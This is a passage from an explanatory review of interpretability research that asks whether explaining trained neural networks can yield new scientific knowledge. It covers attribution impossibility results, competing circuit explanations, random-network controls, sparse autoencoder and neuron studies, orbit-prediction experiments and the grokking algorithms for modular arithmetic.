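| (0, 0) | x₂ first | f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 0, f(2,1) = 2 | 2 | 0 |
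| (1, 1) | x₁ first | f(1,1) = 1, f(2,1) = 2, f(2,1) = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | x₂ first | f(1,1) = 1, f(1,1) = 1, f(2,1) = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The averages are (1, 1) from the baseline (0, 0) and (1, 0) from the baseline (1, 1). Neither is a mistake, since each pair adds up to the difference between the output at (2, 1) and the output at its baseline.

Despite its score of zero, x₂ does matter, since raising it from 1 to 2 would double the output. It gets no credit only because its actual value equals its baseline value. Integrated Gradients, another popular attribution method, has the same property. With an all-black baseline, it gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if a dark patch on a scan is the sign of disease.

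### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem that covers every complete and linear attribution method, so the problem is not limited to unlucky baselines. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the standard software method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

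Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as one input increases slightly. The theorem concerns two models, the rising one and the falling one on which the rule does worst. It states that the rule's probabilities of being right about these two models add up to at most 1, and tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1.

The proof is simplest with a single input feature, where completeness alone determines the score. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model's output rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising. Another's also starts at 0, but reaches 1.5 halfway to the input and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. Both models get a score of 1 − 0 = 1, so no rule based on the score can distinguish the one that is rising at the input from the one that is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues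 show how to build such a pair for any two local behaviours and any score.

The theorem assumes that the input can be varied around the example and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the example with a different one further away. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

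To test whether the worst-case theorem matters for networks that were not trained to be deceptive in this way, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as the slope of the output with respect to each input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

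The theorem does not rule out other ways of answering these questions. The slope is reliable for small enough changes. For larger ones, a user can change the input and run the model again. With ten inputs and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive, with no false alarms.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on how much the drug improved survival. A near-zero value doesn't guarantee this. Removing the rule and repeating the analysis would test its effect more directly.

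*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable when the model is retrained, and complete all at once, where "complete" now means that the ranking decides every pair. Suppose age and blood pressure are strongly correlated, and retraining produces equally accurate networks, some of which rely more on age and others more on blood pressure. A single ranking of the two will be wrong about some of these networks, so a faithful ranking has to change from one network to the next. Leaving the two inputs tied avoids this problem. A tie is less satisfying to a researcher looking for a cause, but it correctly reflects that the networks as a group do not favour either input.

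### Many circuits for one network

Attribution methods such as SHAP work from a model's inputs and outputs. Circuit analysis examines the steps in between, which might make it more likely to have a single right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough that they could try huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

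There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not. An explanation of the network should identify which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if activations above 0.25 count as "on", but "and" if the threshold is 0.75. Because of choices like this, the 85 circuits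 had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they changed the result of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements among the neurons.

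These totals exaggerate the disagreement, since circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately. A reader would also learn the same logic from either of two placements of the same algorithm. But the two algorithms use different intermediate steps, and the test gave no reason to prefer either.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, which is encouraging because large models do many things at once. Still, a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models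 may be different, but think anyone who believes they are needs to show it.

They also question whether a unique explanation is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and neither discredits the other. As with McCormick's sets of mechanisms, a researcher can accept whatever all the surviving explanations agree on, but choosing between them where they disagree reflects the researcher's preferences.

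Even a circuit that is unique within one network might not appear in others. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares 30 small networks that all track with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also examines how language models complete a sentence with the right person's name. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needed three attention heads, the components that move information between words. Five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting values each needed two. The agreement among those five is some evidence that training can favour a particular solution, but someone studying only GPT-2 small would have described a circuit that the others do not share.

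### Finding meaning in untrained networks

Scientists often test a method by applying it to something that cannot contain what they are looking for. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers and making the saliency maps again. Some of the maps still looked plausible. A method that mostly picks out edges will trace the outline of a bird whether or not the network can recognise one, and a person looking at the map may take the outline as evidence that it can.

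*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had not corrected for making a very large number of comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty will look significant by chance.

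The paper reproduces this with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its parameters with random numbers. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, but a standard statistical correction removes that result. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is possible because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, so its activations retain information about the sentence, and the probe can learn from the labels that the numbers for "terrible" indicate a negative one.

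The most detailed test concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features in language models and increasingly in models of biology. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These included the trained model, the model before training, a version with random parameters throughout, and a version with random parameters everywhere except in the layers that convert words to numbers and back. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of words, with new noise each time a word appeared.

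The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model used text that activated each feature to write a short description of it, then used the description to predict which words in new examples would activate the feature. A high score means these predictions were accurate. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random ones.

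Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already in language, and may even add to it. A word such as "Tuesday" enters the network as the same numbers every time, and the network transforms them in a fixed way. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and anyone can describe that feature correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week. The noise control removes this consistency by giving "Tuesday" different numbers each time.

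A feature like this is real, and its description is accurate. But a readable feature is evidence of learning only if readable features are more common in trained networks:

odds after finding it = odds before × P(readable | learned) / P(readable | not learned)

If 80% of features are readable in both trained and untrained networks, the ratio is 1, so finding a readable feature does not change the odds. If only 20% were readable in untrained networks, finding one would multiply the odds by four.

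An autoencoder applied to a random network might still reveal a pattern in the data that nobody had noticed. But the pattern would have come from the data, and the researcher could have found it without training a model. The extraction view depends on explanations recovering what a model learned in training, since that is where the model's advantage over people comes from.

### Different features from the same model

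Sparse autoencoders also start from random values, which a number called the seed determines. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the model, the data and its order the same. They matched every feature from one run with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical.

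Two autoencoder training runs on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared 30% of their 131,000 features. Two runs on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their 32,000 features. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller percentage of their features between runs, and longer training raised the percentage. An older type of autoencoder produced more consistent features across runs, and earlier studies using it on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared.

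Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run was a vague feature for fragments of words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could miss an interesting feature, and could not treat its features as the model's own set of concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than as the features the model truly uses.

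Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Groups of these less stable features often cover the same region of the activations in every run, even though the individual features differ, so it would be a mistake to ask what any one of them means. A feature that keeps reappearing is therefore a better candidate for investigation than one found in a single run.

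### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, who favours models simple enough to read directly, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a post-hoc explanation could not be perfectly faithful even if these technical problems were solved. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the model. Any explanation worth having in addition to the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree, for example, gave a different prediction from its network for roughly one patient in 17.

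Those disagreements may be the cases that matter, because if a model is slightly better than doctors, an explanation that is right about most of its decisions might cover only what doctors already know. Craven and Shavlik's tree kept most of its network's advantage, but other explanations may not.

However, one program can be easier to understand than another that computes the same function. For example, one might add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another uses the simpler formula n(n + 1)/2. If researchers found such a formula for a network's behaviour, they could throw away the network, as Rudin says. That would be a complete success for someone who hopes to extract knowledge. Rudin's argument is therefore a stronger objection to explaining a model that people intend to keep using than to learning from one. It applies to the extraction view mainly where no short equivalent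 exists and any readable explanation has to leave something out.

### Interventions, controls and convergence

Defenders of interpretability can point out that many of these problems affect methods that only observe a model. For example, a probe may find information that the model never uses. But if a researcher switches off a component and the model loses a skill, the component was involved in that skill. An untrained network can't produce this result, because it doesn't have the skill in the first place.

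Interventions can also mislead. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when a researcher removes one, another may compensate and hide the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many conflicting circuit explanations to this redundancy. It also reviews work in which methods that match algorithms to activations found explanations for random networks. The two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues matched to one small network also passed an interventional test.

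Researchers can also misinterpret an intervention that works. They can often steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, and they tend to assume that the vector represents the concept that appears in the output. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Someone who tested it at only one strength would have been confident in a wrong interpretation. Two other vectors each worked well for one task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so they may not be typical.

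Controls are a more general remedy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and reporting only effects larger than those found in the copy. For probes, this removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to find where an effect arises, or use a partly trained copy to find when it appeared during training.

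Better measures also help. In Heap and colleagues' study, counting how many different words activated each feature separated trained from random models, although average description scores could not. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while those in the random models remained tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also cite research on chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that individual words often already match concepts, whereas nothing in a list of chess moves directly corresponds to a knight attacking two pieces at once. The control may therefore be easier to pass in science, where raw data seldom come divided into concepts, but researchers would have to check this for each kind of data.

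The remaining defence is that different models may learn similar things. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, and reported that better language models group things more like vision models do. If so, a researcher has less reason to fear that an explanation describes a quirk of one training run. But the models converge in which things they treat as similar, and two models could agree on that while computing their answers through different circuits.

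### Reading individual neurons

Researchers could avoid much of the trouble with sparse autoencoders if they didn't need to use them. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable. One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Chris Olah's team studied, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A second network, the sparse autoencoder, then has to separate them.

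In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover the original evidence and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that it had been misread. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1 to ordinary problems with its design. Improving the design, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

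Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. Many neurons that appear to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

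In a later, more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to tell passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a rough description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired up to 73% of the repairable damage. They also found that some neurons had several unrelated meanings.

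Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, which explains a mixture that looks arbitrary from the inputs alone. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

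Two researchers who train sparse autoencoders on the same model may get different features. The findings help with this problem directly, because everyone who studies the same model has the same neurons to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, so using neurons need not make explanations longer. But a retrained model would have different neurons, and the descriptions still depend on someone's judgement of what counts as one concept.

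Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons per word 23 open models need to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If this trend continues, the models most likely to contain new knowledge will also take the most work to interpret. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons are probably not superposed, but expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that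 carries information between layers. Many concept vectors are directions in that stream, so readable neurons would not make concept vectors easier to trust.

Most readable neurons also represent concepts people already have, such as Colorado, the *Titanic* or the name John. If a model had a concept that no person shared, the neuron for it would probably be among the 2–4% that Cammarata has not yet understood, along with any that have no clear meaning. Neither the descriptions nor the scores can distinguish these two kinds of neuron, because both depend on how well a neuron fits words that a person or a language model already knows.

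## Experiments where the right law is already known

Researchers who generate training data from a known law can check whether a model that predicts the data well has learned that law. Planetary motion suits this test because it has two correct descriptions. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same force explained much else. A model that predicts orbits accurately might have learned either description, or neither.

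### An accurate model without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. They calculated the orbits from Newton's laws but left out the planets' tiny pull on one another. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced either a week or six months apart. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

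The predictions were very accurate on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, the squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned. The probe examines how a model generalises from very little data. Many functions fit a handful of examples, so a learner's predictions elsewhere depend on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines what happens next. A physicist who saw a few values of an unknown quantity would guess that it depended on the state, and a model that had learned mechanics should generalise in the same way.

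The probe has four steps:

1. The researchers create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the output is a different simple function of the state.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
3. They run all the copies on the same new orbits and measure, for each pair of orbits, how similar the outputs are across copies.
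4. They compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the model works from the state, it should treat two orbits alike whenever the oracle does. But the fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the model had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance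 between them.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law all five times, so the search could find it.

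Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on piecemeal rules of thumb and behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. One fine-tuned network produced all the predictions, and each "galaxy" was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so the network can't literally have five laws. More likely, its predictions follow no short formula, and the search settled on a different bad approximation each time. Either way, nobody could have learned the law of gravity by explaining those predictions.

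The orbits do not reveal the planets' masses, which could also make the test look unfair. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same path around a much heavier sun, although the force on the heavy one is greater. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in each orbit of our solar system so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. For the simulated systems, they included two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies closer in mass, where both masses affect the motion, but the formula from that model, m₁/e^r, was wrong too.

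A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a model may instead learn only enough about the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, and the move each network rated most likely was almost always legal. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the result often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Naming a legal move doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

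Networks that scored better on the probe also tended to learn new tasks about the board better. But the scores may not reflect all the useful information a network has learned. After training on moves, a transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces rose from 75% to 96%, yet its score for treating identical boards alike hardly changed, and its score for distinguishing different boards fell.

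Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values, but didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text. A model can therefore learn a law from text and still fail to apply it to numerical data.

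### Whether the test destroyed the evidence

Fine-tuning changes a network, so a test that uses fine-tuning may not measure what the network had learned beforehand. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and concluded that the network had the knowledge until fine-tuning overwrote it. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance from the sun, and relied on constants such as mass.

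Their alternative leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear probe, which reads a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. Symbolic regression then looks for a formula that matches the probe's output. In tests on unfamiliar orbits and fluids, this method recovered known physical quantities, including the inverse-square weakening of gravity, with correlations above 0.90. When a test altered the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

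Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks on a simulated supernova, but the networks predicted it badly, so probes on the unchanged networks failed. Fine-tuned versions still estimated the energy well because they had learned to do so during fine-tuning.

The linear probe also has weaknesses. In a simulation of turbulent gas, it led to the formula E ≈ 1.48P, close to the true relation between internal energy and pressure, E = 1.5P. But Internò and colleagues had trained the probe on the true energies, and pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the formula confirms only that the network preserved the information, not that it discovered a law.

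For orbits there is a more specific problem. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion follows

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe can therefore read the acceleration from any network that keeps the last two positions and has predicted the next one correctly, however it made the prediction. Internò and colleagues' result is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide what a network contains, but weaker evidence that the network used a law of force to predict the orbits.

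### Fitting an ellipse or computing a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified three choices in Vafa and colleagues' training setup that contributed to the failure.

The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins rather than as an ordinary number. Vafa and colleagues gave each bin a list of random numbers, which training then adjusted. Neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones, so the network had to learn from examples which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues applied a linear probe to these lists in the trained model and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances this badly will have trouble computing a force that depends on distance, unless its later layers correct the errors.

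In smaller experiments on simple waves, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training examples D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Giving the network the coordinates as continuous numbers is simpler and makes the map unnecessary. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that grew as the network built on its own predictions, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. When they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, the network learned to correct such errors. Continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

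Even so, the network computed forces precisely only after Liu and colleagues changed how many positions it could use for each prediction. They used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and for quantities that describe the whole orbit, such as the length and direction of the ellipse.

| Positions available to the network | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
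| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues along it, as Kepler might have done. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse geometrically. The network can still use them to work out the straight-line part of the motion, but it has to compute the acceleration to get the rest right.

This result is awkward for the extraction view, because the network with 100 positions also made the better long-range predictions. A developer who chose the most accurate model would get the one that represented the force less well. Explaining that model would still reveal something true and important, that planets move on ellipses, but would give no hint of a deeper law. The simulated orbits were all ellipses, so a network lost no accuracy by relying on them. If a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, Kepler's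 method would fail, while someone with Newton's law could add the star's pull to the sun's. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with situations unlike its training data, but describe this as speculation.

They present the limit on positions as a very general assumption, that the future depends on the immediate past, which is much weaker than assuming a law of gravity. However, they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need only a position and a velocity. Their sun also had the same strength in every system. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied, so a network would have had to infer it from the planet's motion, and two positions would not have been enough. A researcher who did not know the law could try several limits, but the longest would get the best prediction scores.

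### Recovering gravitation from the solar system

Researchers can use a network to find Newton's law of gravitation if they build in enough of the surrounding physics. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did this with 30 years of data on 31 bodies in the real solar system, comprising the sun, the planets and the larger moons. They used a graph network, which represents objects as points and the interactions between them as links.

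For each link, the network took the displacement between two bodies and computed an interaction that acted on both with equal strength in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number specific to that body to get its acceleration. This follows Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so the adjustable number could only represent a mass and the interaction a force.

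Lemos and colleagues built in several other assumptions. The network received only relative positions, so its predictions could not depend on where the solar system was. They rotated the data at random during training to teach it that direction did not matter. They gave it distances on a logarithmic scale because the distances ranged over several orders of magnitude. They measured its errors against the true accelerations.

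Three things were left to find: the gravitational constant, the masses of the planets and moons relative to the sun, and how the force depends on the masses and the distance. After training the network, Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the part that computed the force. The search could only add, subtract, multiply and divide its inputs, which included the distance, and it favoured short formulas. The highest-scoring of more than 100 million candidates had the form of Newton's law, with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r².

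The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The network's paths drifted away from the real ones after several months, and its mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%, and the predictions matched those from Newtonian gravity with the correct values. Most of the masses that were still inaccurate belonged to bodies with little influence on the others, such as Venus, which has no moons.

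A perfectly faithful explanation would have reproduced the network's errors. The search removed them because it favored a simple formula, so the resulting explanation was less faithful to the network but closer to the true law.

Lemos and colleagues say that running symbolic regression directly on the data, without the network, would have taken orders of magnitude longer, partly because the masses were also unknown. The network could estimate the forces and masses together, which left a much smaller problem for symbolic regression. This supports a modest form of the extraction view, in which training a model makes a law easier to find. But Lemos and colleagues also say that they could recover the law only because they had assumed Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

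The same method has also found a formula that nobody had before. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes an earlier application of the method to a detailed simulation of dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity affects galaxies. The formula predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. People had written the simulation's rules without knowing that this formula followed from them. The formula is a better example of new knowledge than rediscovering gravitation, though astronomers would need to check it against observations before treating it as a fact about the universe.

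### An algorithm that nobody designed

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues give one of the most complete accounts of how a trained network works. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap round at 113, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. Unlike Lemos and colleagues, they did not decide in advance what each part of the network would represent.

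On a clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn and another 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the next steps. The network combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

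cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

When a is 210 degrees and b is 240 degrees, cos(a + b) is 0 and sin(a + b) is 1, the same as for 90 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle does not reliably separate neighbouring answers. On the clock, 2 and 4 would each score 0.87, against 1 for the correct answer, 3. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score above 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. On a second clock where each hour is 150 degrees, 2 and 4 would each score −0.87 and 3 would again score 1. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for 2 and 4, and at most 1 for any other answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in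 Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such speeds and confirmed their account by removing parts of the network.

The builders could have written a one-line program for the task, but they had not designed this algorithm. Recovering it is strong evidence that researchers can sometimes find an unplanned method in a network. They learned only about the network, however, because mathematicians had known the trigonometry for centuries.

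They also needed that mathematics to recognise the algorithm. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed harder to interpret, because the usual analysis found every possible speed instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using an analysis suited to addition. In an analysis suited to multiplication, a few speeds stood out again, and the results showed that the network converts multiplication into addition.

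The conversion turns multiplication into addition, as a table of logarithms does. When totals start again at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 4 as the fourth power and 5 as the fifth. To multiply 4 by 5, one adds the exponents to get 9, which becomes 3 because exponents start again at 6. The third power of 3 is 27, which leaves 6 after removing multiples of 7. Multiplying directly gives 20, which also leaves 6. A researcher who knew only the first analysis might have concluded that the network had no simple method. Some of what looks unreadable in other networks may also become readable with the right mathematics, though nobody can know in advance which parts.

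Networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the method above the clock and described another called the pizza. The pizza method starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 7 and 8, this point lies in the direction of 225 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock again. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the halfway point is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network has to rely on its other circles. A network's design and training settings can affect which method it learns. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) associates the pizza method with networks that have no attention heads.

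Other results suggest that different networks learn similar algorithms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in a very different kind of network, which produces the answer as an image. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that the various networks share a more abstract algorithm. If it is right, a researcher could trust the general description of one network more than the details.

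In arithmetic, it matters little which of the two methods a network uses, since both add correctly. If the two networks had modelled a cell, a biologist would want to know which method the cell used, and could not tell from the networks' perfect scores.

### Building mechanisms into training

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that researchers cannot simply extract explanatory structure from a finished model and must encourage it during training. They treat Vafa and colleagues' work on orbits as the clearest evidence, and also cite models of gene regulation. They think interpretability often disappoints because the model, however well researchers can read it, never learned the mechanism.

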